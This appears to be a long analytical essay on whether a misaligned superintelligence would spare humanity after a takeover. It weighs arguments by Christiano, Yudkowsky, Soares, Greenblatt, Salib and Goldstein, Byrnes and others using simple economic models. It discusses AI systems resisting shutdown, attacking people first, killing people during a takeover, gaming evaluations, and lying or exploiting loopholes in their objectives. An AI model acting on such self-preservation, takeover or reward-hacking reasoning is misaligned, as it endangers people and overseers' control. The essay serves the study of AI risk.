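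Grace estimated what it would cost to hire ants as cleaners. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3 if they accept sugar, so $5 might tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip a small animal's carcass at about 70 grams a day. Grace guessed that fewer than 50 grams of crumbs fall on the floor of a small cafeteria each day, so the colony could keep it clean for much less than a human cleaner would charge.

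Grace argues that we don't hire ants because we can't communicate with them. We can't, for example, offer them honey in the garden in exchange for leaving the house. An AI could talk to us, so it wouldn't face this obstacle. She concedes that ants can do things we can't, while AI may eventually be able to do everything people can.

Her honey example suggests that even people with no useful skills would have something to sell, because they could agree to get out of the way. An indifferent AI might accept such a deal if moving people took fewer resources than killing them. But they would need somewhere to go that the AI had no better use for.

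Kiel Brennan-Marquez tells a parable about bees in reply to Bostrom's story of sparrows who plan to raise an owl as their servant. In 10,000 BC, some learned bees notice that *Homo sapiens* is growing more capable and start writing papers about the risk that humans will wipe them out. The danger is real, but the bees have overlooked pollination, which gives humans a selfish reason to keep them alive. Brennan-Marquez thinks people could be similarly valuable to an AI. He also thinks an AI might avoid us, as divers avoid jellyfish, or ignore us, as we ignore plankton.

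Brennan-Marquez grants that a more capable AI could destroy people more easily, but it could also cooperate with them or avoid them more easily, so he sees no reason to expect capability alone to make catastrophe more likely. He overlooks that greater capability also makes it easier to do without people. If farmers had cheap mechanical pollinators, they would have less reason to look after bees. Being ignored isn't always safe either. He acknowledges that human activity has left many rainforest species worse off, even though humans were indifferent to them.

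### Side effects and prices

An AI might want nothing that people own and still poison them with its waste. Following the economist Ronald Coase, Thompson suggests that people could pay it to pollute less. Suppose a cleaner process would cost the AI 10 and spare people 100 in damage. Any payment between 10 and 100 would leave both better off. Thompson adds that the greater the damage, the more reason people have to find a way to pay. The deal works only if agreeing on terms and enforcing them doesn't cost too much.

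People would probably have nothing to pay with, since Thompson has in mind an AI that needs nothing from them. If they did own something the AI wanted, it might be able to take that by force. And once an AI learned that people would pay it to stop polluting, it would have a reason to threaten more pollution.

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, studies a restraint that needs no bargain between people and AI. In his model, each firm gives an AI an amount of computing capacity, A. The AI spends b of it on an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem behind it, and the rest on useful work. It chooses b to maximise

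m·Π(A − b) + f(b)

Π is the firm's profit, f is the AI's score on the unauthorised task, and m is the fraction of profit the firm can expect to keep, given the chance of a loss that hits the whole economy.

When AIs do less useful work, firms want fewer workers, and wages fall. Lower wages make useful AI work more profitable at the margin, which gives the AIs a reason to divert less. This effect, which Pinter calls price discipline, restrains the AIs at the expense of workers.

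The discipline weakens because diversion also makes the economy-wide loss more likely, and that loss reduces profits but not the AI's score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one more unit of capacity would add 10 to profit or 9 to the score. If m is 1, the AI uses the unit for work. If the risk of a loss lowers m to 0.8, the work is worth only 8 to the AI, so it diverts the unit. AIs in other firms face the same choice, so the prospect of a loss can encourage the diversion that makes the loss more likely. The same economy may therefore settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

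Pinter asked leading AI models to suggest realistic values for the economic model, and their central answers implied a single outcome with fairly little diversion. He treats the exercise as exploratory, and AI models' opinions about AI misbehaviour are weak evidence. The economic model also assumes that the AI values the firm's profit, perhaps because profit pays for its computing power. An AI that cared only about its score and could get computing power elsewhere would not respond to these prices.

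### Staying dangerous

If people were no longer useful to an AI, they might still be dangerous to it. This could make it wary of attacking them, but it could also give it a reason to attack first. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that present law gives both sides an incentive to attack. An AI company owns its AI and can delete it at will. If the AI's goals differ even partly from the company's, the company gains by replacing it with one whose goals are closer. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, and the government would probably take the company's side.

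They model this as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. Here is a version with invented payoffs, with people's first and the AI's second:

| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People stay peaceful | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI stays peaceful, people get 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and each gets 1.

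Salib and Goldstein reject two remedies. Threatening the AI with further penalties has little effect if it already expects people to switch it off. Giving it a right not to be switched off also does little, because people can't credibly promise to respect that right as AIs become more capable. The right also helps the AI only by making people worse off, so it may not make peace attractive to both sides.

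They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. An AI could then, for example, agree to supply a cancer cure in return for computing power. People and AIs couldn't just sign a contract not to destroy each other, since nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it. But billions of small deals could make peace worth more to each side than defeating the other.

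Suppose these deals add 4 to each side's payoff from peace. If the AI is peaceful, people now get 7 by staying peaceful too and only 5 by attacking. But if they expect the AI to attack, they still do better by attacking first, which gets them 1 instead of 0. Trade therefore makes peace stable only when each side expects the other to be peaceful. Salib and Goldstein think law can also help with this by giving everyone a shared idea of what others will do.

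Salib and Goldstein's argument covers AIs of moderate power, which they define as roughly human-level, with wide margins in both directions. People can switch off a weaker AI. A much stronger one may need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. Salib and Goldstein hope that comparative advantage will keep people valuable even to some AIs far more capable than humans. Yudkowsky's objection applies to this hope, because an AI that could use people's land more profitably without them would gain more from victory than from trade. If it had been allowed to own property in the meantime, it would also have more resources to fight with.

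### An AI that can't control its own helpers

Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, describes a restraint that would work even if people were neither useful nor dangerous to the AI. He starts with what economists call a jungle economy, in which the strong take whatever the weak have. A paperclip AI begins with no power and has to use resources to get more. If each increase in power lets it seize more resources than the increase used up, it keeps going until it has everything.

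Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by building other AIs with specialised goals. To become more powerful, the paperclip AI would have to switch on an AI whose goal was to accumulate power. This new AI would be stronger than its maker and would use every resource it could seize to become stronger still. That would leave the paperclip AI with no paperclips, so it doesn't switch the new AI on.

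Gans argues that a paperclip AI would not build a power-seeking AI, because that AI could take its resources. It would still build AIs that research better ways of making paperclips, because they couldn't take anything from it. Those AIs would have the same reason not to build a power-seeking AI. None of these AIs could take anything by force, so they could get resources only through voluntary trade, and Gans concludes that a paperclip AI could not make people worse off.

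Gans argues that the paperclip AI would have trouble controlling its helpers, even though its goal is much easier to write down than human values are. If it built an AI whose only goal was to seize resources and hand them over, that helper could never be certain that it had enough power or that its job was finished. The helper would therefore keep accumulating power and avoid switching itself off, using up resources that its maker wanted for paperclips.

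The result depends much more on the assumption that an AI must build separate AIs to improve itself. If it could become more powerful while keeping its original goal, it would have no separate AI to fear, and in Gans's model it could again take everything. Thompson deliberately considers that harder case, in which the AI is strong enough to control any AIs it creates. Gans leaves open whether a real AI could change itself that much and still be sure of wanting the same things.

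## How much concern it would take to spare humanity

A powerful AI that gives human welfare zero weight takes what people need to live whenever this gains it more than it loses. An AI that cares about people slightly might do exactly the same. To see how much concern would change its behaviour, let 1 stand for the most the AI could achieve if it ignored people altogether. The *cost of sparing humanity*, c, is the share of this that it gives up by leaving people alive and their habitat intact. Let w be the value it places on their survival, as a share of the same total. (This is the earlier weight on human welfare in different units.) The AI then gets

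1 − c + w

if it spares people and 1 if it doesn't, so it spares them when

w > c

Suppose the paperclip AI could make a quadrillion paperclips by ignoring people and a million fewer by sparing them. Then c, the share of paperclips it would lose by sparing them, is one billionth. The AI spares people if it would give up two million paperclips to keep them alive, but if it would give up only half a million, it kills them just as an AI with no concern for them would.

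Every weight from zero up to c therefore leads to the same behaviour, so the argument from indifference doesn't depend on the weight being exactly zero. This partly answers the objection that a messy process would be unlikely to produce an exact zero. But the range is only as wide as c. If w were equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.01 and 0.01, the chance of it falling between zero and one billionth would be about 1 in 20 million.

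We could instead treat w as equally likely to fall in each tenfold range from 10⁻¹⁸ to 1, which would give it a 50% chance of being below a billionth. And if training gives the AI a goal that doesn't involve people at all, w is zero and how small c is doesn't matter.

### What sparing people would cost

In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Sparing people would mainly slow the AI down. An AI that industrialised the Earth as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and incidentally kill a lot of people. Christiano guessed that keeping the planet livable would delay it by "more like a month than a year", and that people who share Soares's views about how fast AI will advance should estimate hours or days. He also thought that pollution from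 rapid industry was a much more plausible cause of death than solar collectors blocking the sun.

A month is worth little to an AI that wants as much matter and energy as possible, because it has a very long future in which to use them. By waiting, it mainly loses the galaxies that the expansion of the universe carries out of its reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated that about 20 billion galaxies are still close enough for a civilisation starting from Earth to affect. The edge of that region is about 16 billion light years away, and each year of waiting brings it roughly one light year closer. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the region shrinks by about 3 parts in 16 billion a year, or nearly four galaxies. A month's delay loses about one part in 60 billion, which is within Christiano's range.

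The resources an AI would need to spare people also depend on what counts as sparing them. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, estimates that preserving the Earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people alive in a shelter while the oceans boil would take less. Scanning their brains and running the scans on computers might take only a trillionth. An AI that cared enough to run the scans but not to preserve the environment might save people in a form that many of them would not regard as survival.

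### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, Yudkowsky described an AI that surrounds the sun with solar collectors. If it leaves a hole so that the Earth still gets light, it loses 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sun's output. Yudkowsky compared this to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman with $170 billion, for $77.18.

The arithmetic is right. Seen from the sun, the Earth is a disc of radius r at a distance d, so the share of sunlight it intercepts is the area of the disc divided by the area of a sphere of radius d:

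πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)²

Earth has a radius of 6,370 kilometres and orbits 149.6 million kilometres from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. The same share of $170 billion is about $77.

Keeping people alive without preserving the rest of the planet would take far less energy. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts. The Earth receives about 200,000 times that much power from sunlight. On Arnault's scale, the energy in people's bodies would cost less than a twentieth of a cent, though the total would be higher because producing food wastes some energy.

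Yudkowsky takes these tiny numbers to show that the size of the solar system doesn't matter. An AI that wanted to keep people alive could easily do so even in a much smaller solar system, and one that didn't want to would have no reason to give up even the twentieth of a cent. His argument succeeds against the people he was answering, who thought an AI would leave the Earth alone simply because there is so much energy elsewhere, but it doesn't address Christiano's claim that w might be slightly above zero.

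Several readers objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his charitable giving at around $100 million, enough for about 1.3 million gifts of $77. Yudkowsky had anticipated this kind of objection, arguing that even if Arnault spent his entire fortune on random things at $77 each, he could fund fewer than three billion of them, far fewer than the number of possible things.

One reader wrote a parody in which people beg a future model called GPT-100 to spare the Earth. It replies that the GPT-99s would then want an Earth too, and after them the GPT-98s, and that humans did little to preserve the Neanderthals. Others answered that people would be asking to keep something they already had, from a machine that would not exist without them. If an AI set aside a thousandth of its resources for claims like this, and each took a billionth of its resources, it could satisfy a million of them.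 Humanity would then have to rank among the AI's million favourite causes. That doesn't seem hard for the species that built it, but only if the AI cares at least somewhat about who built it or who was there first.

### When the cost is higher

The estimate of a billionth or less applies to a patient AI that has already won and has no rivals. Without those conditions, the concern needed to spare humanity, c, can be millions of times larger.

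The amount of concern needed depends most on how patient the AI is. Suppose an AI values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait. If sparing people delays its whole project by a month, it loses about 0.08% of its goal, which is more than 800,000 times a billionth of that goal. A mild preference for the present, like most people's, would therefore outweigh a concern for people that was tiny but still well above Christiano's figures. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because much of the value would be gone by the time they succeeded and because they would be more willing to accept a deal from humans.

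An AI also gives up more by sparing humanity if it has rivals. Say two AIs are racing to claim the same resources and would each end up with half. If one pauses for a month to protect the Earth and gets 40% instead, it gives up a fifth of its share, so c is 0.2. If both paused, each would still get half and lose almost nothing. Both might care enough about people to prefer this, but if they can't make a binding agreement, neither will pause. This is why Christiano thought conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Gaining a few days could greatly affect which AI gets the resources, even though it hardly changes the total that AIs can get.

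Sparing people during the takeover itself also requires a large sacrifice. If killing most people would raise an AI's chance of success from 98% to 99%, sparing them means giving up about a hundredth of what it expects to achieve, which is ten million times as much as a billionth. A weak AI is more likely than a strong one to face this choice, since a strong one could win without killing anybody.

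Soares replied to Christiano that he didn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could more easily gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, c falls to its low value soon after the takeover, and people's survival then depends mostly on whether the AI cares about them at all.

Even an AI with w above c might never act on its concern for humans. Greenblatt points out that people and organisations rarely pursue priorities well when they are extremely small and take very few resources, because someone has to make the effort. He thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would want people to live, know that it wanted this, and never get around to arranging it.

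### Would an AI care even that much?

Christiano bases his argument that an AI might care a little about humanity on how people behave. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thinks most human societies would spend much more than that on preserving the environment, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects AI preferences to come from a similarly messy process. An AI could care slightly about the civilisation that created it in many ways, and he knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence in ruling them all out. He could imagine lowering his estimate of the chance that an AI cares a little to 50%, but not to 10%.

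This is a good reason to doubt anyone who is sure that w is zero, but it is weaker evidence that w is positive. Humans are a single example, and their concern for strangers and fictional characters developed in circumstances that no AI shares, though AI models learn from what humans have written.

Soares conceded in his reply that he hadn't thought much about the question, since he cared more about what happens to the rest of the universe. More importantly, he conceded that an AI was moderately likely to care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". But he expected such an AI to build an improved version of humanity rather than keep the existing one, and he counts that as killing us.

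His objection concerns w, because c stays as small as before. An AI that wants many humanlike beings could make them out of other matter and leave the Earth alone, giving up almost nothing. But if it sees nothing special in the people already here, and the Earth would hold more of the improved version, it gains slightly by replacing them. So when Soares says that making an AI care a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem, he means making it care about actual people, and keep caring once it can get exactly what it wants. Another commenter reasoned that an AI with a preference for something about humans may keep them well while its options are limited, but may stop when it can satisfy that preference in some much more extreme way.

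An offer from someone else could also push the AI past the threshold. If another party would give it a share p of its goal in exchange for keeping people alive, it spares them when w + p > c. Because c is so small, even an AI that gives people zero weight might accept. Greenblatt suggests that the offer could come from aliens the AI meets later, among others. Christiano suggests that humans, in outcomes where they kept control, could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward the ones that treat people kindly. A real AI might then be kind in case it was in such a simulation. Soares found it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but not that the more elaborate versions of this idea work. He also said that people who ask why an AI would kill them want to know whether it would leave them alone, not whether aliens might buy them for a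 zoo.

In the same thread, Greenblatt gave rough personal estimates of how likely a misaligned AI would be to kill most or all people if it took over. He first put the chance that it kills more than 99% of people at 50%, and the chance that it kills everyone at two thirds of that. He later lowered the first figure to about 20% and put the chance that it kills more than half of people at 40%.

In his longer notes, which he describes as low-effort and very speculative, he shows how such numbers fit together. He thinks it about 85% likely that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, counting payments from others. He gives about 20% to the possibility that such a motive isn't enough, because of impatience, rivalry or neglect. Then

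0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

so small motives exist and suffice about 70% of the time. After some adjustments, including a 30% chance that the AI cares much more than a little, he gets a 15% chance that industrial expansion causes human extinction. Adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want to kill people, he ends up with a 25% chance of extinction and expects about half of all people to die. He counts it as death if an AI changes someone beyond recognition without consent.

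A reader who accepted the structure of this calculation put the chance that an AI would care even a little at 10–15%. At 12%, the product above falls from 0.68 to about 0.1. Most of that 10–15% came from the prospect of dealing with aliens, and only 1% from preferences the AI picked up in training. The reader argued that so much would have to go right for an AI to care about humans for their own sake that such an AI would not have taken over. This seems to dismiss the possibility too quickly. An AI that valued humanity at a millionth of its goal would hardly be discouraged from seizing power if it expected to gain a great deal, but once in power it would be a thousand times over the threshold.

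The two estimates differ by a factor of about seven on a quantity that nobody has measured. In both, the answer depends mostly on this quantity, which would not be true if sparing people took a lot of resources.

### Care of the wrong kind

The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It accepts for the sake of argument that an AI spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would pick up preferences from whatever its training data mentions, and they think this tendency may be a human quirk. They also doubt that an AI would keep such preferences after reflecting on itself. But their main reply is that most versions of this preference don't give people what they would hope for. They list many examples, and it helps to ask whether anybody would survive in each one.

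| What the AI does | Do people survive? |
|---|---|
| Grants every wish without safeguards | No, once somebody wishes for everyone's destruction |
| Counts all animals nearly equally and builds a paradise for nematodes | Probably not, if it needs the space |
| Edits people to suit its other preferences | It depends how far the edits go |
| Moves everyone's digitised brain into a simulation and leaves them to it | Only if a digital copy of you is still you; the first to master the simulation become dictators for ever |
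| Keeps people apart and gives each of them limited wishes | Yes, but most of them ruin their minds or lives |
| Builds a small world that satisfies spite and vengeance as well as love | Yes, in a world full of cruelty |
| Governs by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years | Yes, but they can't outgrow those values |
| Lets humanity develop but steers it towards the AI's own tastes | Yes, though their descendants may be unrecognisable |
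| Shares every human value except the love of novelty | Yes, repeating the same best day for ever |

Only the first two examples clearly threaten survival. Whether the next two do depends on what we count as surviving. In the remaining five, the AI keeps people alive but gives them futures that range from dull to horrible. Yudkowsky and Soares call the last example implausible, since engineers who could instil every value except one could presumably instil that one too.

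The supplement concludes that an AI must care about people "in precisely the right way" to give them anything. The examples support this if "anything" means a good future, but much less if it means staying alive. Not wanting to die is one of the simplest and most widely shared human preferences, and an AI would have to misread people badly to miss it. Many of the other futures also depend on an AI that doesn't ask people whether they like the results, or doesn't care about the answer. If it cared partly about what people object to, they could object. Someone who wants a good future for humanity should still worry about the whole table, but someone who mainly wants to know whether their children will live can take a little comfort from the lower half.

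### Slight dislike

The reasoning that makes slight concern powerful also applies to slight dislike. A slightly negative w matters in cases where an indifferent AI would spare people. If people were useful to the AI on balance, it would gain by sparing them, and c would be below zero. If keeping them improved its results by a trillionth, an indifferent AI would keep them, but an AI that valued getting rid of them at a billionth of its goal would not, even though the dislike would hardly affect any of its other decisions.

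If a messy process were as likely to produce slight dislike of people as slight concern for them, and people were neither very useful to the AI nor much of a burden, they would survive about half the time. A more hopeful estimate requires a reason to expect the process to lean towards concern, not just an argument that w is unlikely to be exactly zero.

Greenblatt thinks active motives for killing people are unlikely. They could arise because people feature so heavily in training that an AI ends up with odd preferences about them, or because it threatens people to get something from someone else. He gives these motives an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction. He expects that an AI that reflected on its preferences would usually drop any that were so specific to people currently alive.

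Keeping people alive would take an AI the same amount of resources, c, whether it did so out of kindness or to make them suffer. One reader of Yudkowsky's sunlight essay complained, fairly, that people who talk about how few resources an AI would need to spare humanity rarely also mention outcomes worse than death.

### Near misses

An AI could produce such an outcome without disliking anybody. On his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik argues that an AI whose objective is close to human values but wrong in some detail could be worse than one that ignores them. He calls this a *near miss*. In his simplest example, designers give an AI a perfect description V of everything people value, but an error flips its sign. The AI then maximises −V and fills the galaxies it can reach with the things people most want to avoid. A paperclip AI could not do this on purpose, because nothing in its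 objective describes what people hate.

Tomasik gives a real example of this kind of mistake. In 2016, John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, got an email warning him to change his password, and an aide asked the IT staff whether it was real. A colleague meant to reply that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into Podesta's account. If the colleague had typed gibberish, no harm would have followed.

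In his second example, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as it can, but it has a slightly wrong idea of a happy mind and creates vast numbers of beings with severe depression or anxiety. Their suffering would be much less intense than under the flipped sign because the AI isn't trying to cause it. But even an AI that devoted only a billionth of its resources to this project could fill about 20 galaxies, by Ord's count.

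Whether a near miss makes it a mistake to give an AI a particular value depends on how much room there is for things to get better or worse. Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. An AI that minimised suffering could remove that millionth at most, while one with the sign flipped would add nearly all the rest. If the chance of a flip is p, the attempt does more harm than good when

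p × 1 > 0.000001

or roughly when a flip is more likely than one in a million. For something rare that we want more of, such as happiness, the sum comes out the other way, since a flipped objective could remove only the little that would have existed anyway. (It would still matter, of course, if the AI filled the universe with misery instead.)

Tomasik also suggests that the risk of a near miss rises and then falls as people do more alignment research. With no research, AIs end up with goals far from human values, such as making paperclips, while perfect research gives them the values people intended. Nobody knows whether more research would now raise or lower the risk. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue more generally that risks of this kind deserve comparison with the risk of extinction.

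Tomasik doesn't claim that near misses are worse overall than indifference, and he says he doesn't know enough to have firm opinions. A paperclip AI might run simulations of creatures in agony if they helped it plan, while an AI with roughly human values might at least avoid the worst tortures. The flipped sign he describes is probably the easiest error to catch, because an AI that did the opposite of what its designers wanted would likely fail its first test. The slightly wrong idea of happiness is harder to catch, since an AI could behave well for years before it had the power to create minds.

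## Objectives that mix other goals with concern for people

The paperclip AI has a single aim, which somebody wrote down. Companies instead make today's large AI models by training a neural network to predict vast amounts of human writing, then adjusting it according to how people, or other AIs, rate its answers. Critics of the zero-weight assumption expect a system made this way to pick up many aims. Some of those aims would probably concern people, since people wrote the text and gave many of the ratings.

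Thompson moves rather quickly from misalignment to zero weight. He notes that designers may state a goal wrongly and that training may instil a different goal from the one they stated, then concludes that a superintelligence "will not consider the interests of humans". Either mistake would give the AI some aims its designers didn't want, but it could still have others they did want.

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope went further in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, according to a reply by Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI designs. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* reports that Pope had recently won a $50,000 prize for an essay attacking the idea of a "sharp left turn", in which AI suddenly becomes much more capable and its values diverge from ours.

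Belrose and Pope think human values are easy for a network to learn and use in making decisions. If so, an AI would become aligned well before it became capable of destroying civilisation. They also point out that developers can adjust the inside of a network directly, while parents and governments have to rely on persuasion, rewards and punishments. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Byrnes objected that the argument might not hold if training methods changed. Belrose denied that the argument depended on future AI resembling a language model, as long as developers could still adjust the network directly.

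Sam Marks, commenting on Byrnes's reply, wasn't sure that human ratings would produce concern for people. In his example, people press a thumbs-up button exactly when they are happy, throughout training. The AI could come to value either their happiness or the button, and the two ideas may be about equally simple for a network that understands the world well. He added that many people get addicted to things, which looks a bit like valuing the button.

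Caplan had made a broader objection in 2016. He granted that AIs aren't automatically nice, but he called this "a flimsy reason to worry" because humans aren't automatically nice either. He thought the argument needed a stronger premise, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being "dangerously un-nice". He found this plausible, but only because many governments would build such AIs on purpose, and that scared him no more than un-nice governments already do. The prospect of AIs playing a larger part even made him a little less worried, given how much human error and passion have mattered in nuclear politics.

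Caplan was right that "not automatically nice" describes a wide range of AIs, including some that would treat people quite well. But he had also agreed that a paperclip maximizer would take people apart without hating them, and one of his readers pointed out that this seems to make a dangerous AI easy to build by accident. Another reader thought humans are nice to one another largely because they depend on one another. If a superintelligence didn't depend on people, the comparison with humanity would give little reason to expect it to be nice to them.

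### What one per cent of the weight buys

Suppose the critics are right, and an AI gives 99% of its weight to other aims and 1% to people. It has one unit of resources to divide. It spends g on its other aims and h on people, so g + h = 1. If the value of each is simply proportional to the resources it gets, the AI maximises

0.99g + 0.01h

If the AI moved a hundredth of the unit to people, it would lose 0.0099 and gain 0.0001, so it gives people nothing, as a zero-weight AI would. It would still give them nothing if their weight were 49%.

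Now suppose both values are logarithmic, so that doubling the resources for either aim always adds the same amount of value to it. The AI maximises

0.99 ln g + 0.01 ln h

The AI does best when a little more of the resource would add the same amount to either term, which means 0.99/g = 0.01/h. This gives h = 0.01, so people get 1%. If the AI were dividing the roughly 20 billion galaxies that Ord thinks are within reach, people would get about 200 million.

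The weights are the same in both cases. What differs is how fast the value of extra resources falls as an aim gets more of them:

| Value of an amount x, for both aims | People's share |
|---|---|
| x | 0 |
| √x | 0.01% |
| ln x | 1% |
| −1/x | 9.1% |

Diminishing returns alone don't guarantee people anything, though. If the values were ln(1 + g) and ln(1 + h), both would have diminishing returns, but people would still get nothing. The first small amount of resources would be worth only 0.01 per unit if it went to people, while the last small amount spent on the other aims would be worth 0.495 per unit. Plain logarithms do guarantee people a share, because ln h falls without limit as h approaches zero. For the same reason, the AI would refuse any gamble that had any chance of leaving people with nothing, however much it stood to gain.

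The value of the two aims needn't grow with resources in the same way either. If one unit of resources is everything on Earth and only the value of people's share is logarithmic, people get about 1% of the Earth, and their share doesn't grow even after the AI has taken over the galaxy. If only the value of the other aims is logarithmic, the AI spends its first 99 Earths' worth of resources on those aims and gives people everything after that, but there may be no people left by then.

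All of these examples assume that whatever people receive is entirely lost to the AI's other aims. An AI with some concern for people could value their survival far more than what it would give up by sparing them, so it might leave them alive even if it would never share its resources.

### Sharing a dollar

Economists study the same problem with small sums of money. In the simplest version of Levine's model, a person puts a fixed weight on someone else's payoff and keeps all of a dollar whenever that weight is below 1. Levine also let the weight depend on the other person, so that someone who seems altruistic gets more weight than someone who seems spiteful. An AI with preferences like these might care about people in general and still treat its critics badly.

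A fixed positive weight is hard to reconcile with how people play the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, both get nothing. People often reject low offers. Collins, in *Distribution*, notes that rejecting an offer harms both players, so somebody who does so must be giving a negative weight to one of the payoffs. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), report that the vast majority of offers fall between 40% and 50% of the sum, with almost none below 20%.

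They explain this by supposing that some people dislike unequal outcomes. With two players, a player who gets x while the other gets y has a utility of

x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

Here α measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and β how much she dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0 and below 1. They also assume that β is no larger than α, because people generally mind being behind more than being ahead.

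Let an AI divide one dollar with a person, keeping x. If it keeps at least half, it is ahead by 2x − 1, and its utility is

x − β(2x − 1) = β + (1 − 2β)x

When β is below one half, the last term grows with x, so the AI keeps the whole dollar. When β is above one half, the term shrinks as x grows, so the AI shares equally. (It never gives away more than half, since it would then be both poorer and behind.)

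| β | Utility from keeping everything | Utility from sharing equally | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Keeps everything |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Keeps everything |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 | Keeps everything |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either, or anything in between |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Shares equally |

An AI with a β of 0.49 dislikes being ahead almost half as much as it likes money, yet it would divide dollars exactly as an AI with a β of zero would. People are less all-or-nothing. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that in experiments where one person divides the money, a fair number seem to dislike being ahead more and more as their lead grows.

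With more people, the AI is even less likely to share. Fehr and Schmidt average the gaps between a player and everybody else. If the AI is ahead of m people and gives a dollar to one of them, its lead over that person shrinks by 2 and its lead over each of the others by 1. The average lead falls by (m + 1)/m, so the gift is worthwhile only if β is above m/(m + 1). With nine people, this threshold is 0.9. With eight billion, it is so close to 1 that almost no value of β that Fehr and Schmidt allow would be enough. They rule out a β of 1 because a player with that value would throw away a dollar to reduce her lead.

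An AI with a small positive β that keeps the whole dollar would still throw somebody a rope, because the rope is worth much more to the recipient than to the AI. If a gift lowers the AI's payoff by 1 and raises the payoff of the one person it is dealing with by k, it narrows the gap between them by 1 + k, so the AI gives it whenever β is above 1/(1 + k). If k is a million, a β of about one millionth is enough, provided the AI is still better off than the person afterwards.

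Social preferences can also make an AI more dangerous. A player whose α (dislike of being behind) is 4 would, when behind, give up a dollar to take $1.25 from the other player. In the ultimatum game, a player with an α of 1 rejects any offer below a third of the total. An AI that owned little and disliked being behind might therefore refuse or sabotage a deal that would make both sides richer, while a zero-weight AI would accept it.

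In 2002 Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin proposed a model in which a player who is behind can still give the other's payoff some positive weight. A player who is ahead weighs the two payoffs as in Fehr and Schmidt's model, so the threshold for sharing a dollar is again one half. In Charness and Rabin's experiments, people seemed to care more about raising everyone's payoffs, especially the lowest, than about reducing differences. Fehr and Schmidt's 2006 handbook survey has a section on equality versus efficiency. Which model an AI resembles matters most while people still own nearly everything, because the AI would then be behind.

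Competition can also hide concern for others. Fehr and Schmidt show that in some markets a single selfish player can induce many players who strongly dislike inequality to act selfishly too. If somebody else will take an unfair deal anyway, turning it down doesn't make the outcome fairer. Similarly, several AIs might prefer to leave people's farmland alone, but if another will seize it regardless, they save nothing by holding back. Conversely, a few fair-minded players can sometimes make it worthwhile for a selfish majority to cooperate.

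### Byrnes's case for ruthlessness

Byrnes doubts that a superintelligence would have the kind of mixed objective assumed so far. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), he argues that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would by default lie, cheat and steal whenever this was useful, and wouldn't care whether anyone lived or died.

Byrnes starts from the premise that such an AI could found a company and run it for years, or invent a new branch of science. Nothing does this by acting at random, so something must explain how the AI finds the right actions. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. The AI may imitate people who are good at the task, or it may want certain things to happen and search for actions that bring them about. He calls the second *consequentialism*. AI researchers produce it with planning programs and with *reinforcement learning*,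 in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward.

An AI that searches for whatever works is ruthless by default, whereas one that imitates people isn't, because most people aren't ruthless. Byrnes supports this with the experience of people who built search-based systems before language models became dominant, and who often saw them exploit loopholes in their objectives. If the objective is that a person should be happy, the search may settle on drugging her by force, and an aversion to lying becomes an aversion to getting caught.

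Byrnes believes that language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, which is why he doesn't consider them ruthless. But he thinks imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know. Humans invented language, science and industry without anyone to copy, which he credits to consequentialism in the brain. Companies will want AIs that can do the same, so somebody will either modify language models to be consequentialist or replace them with another kind of AI that is. He expects them to be replaced, but thinks both routes lead to ruthlessness unless researchers find a way to prevent it.

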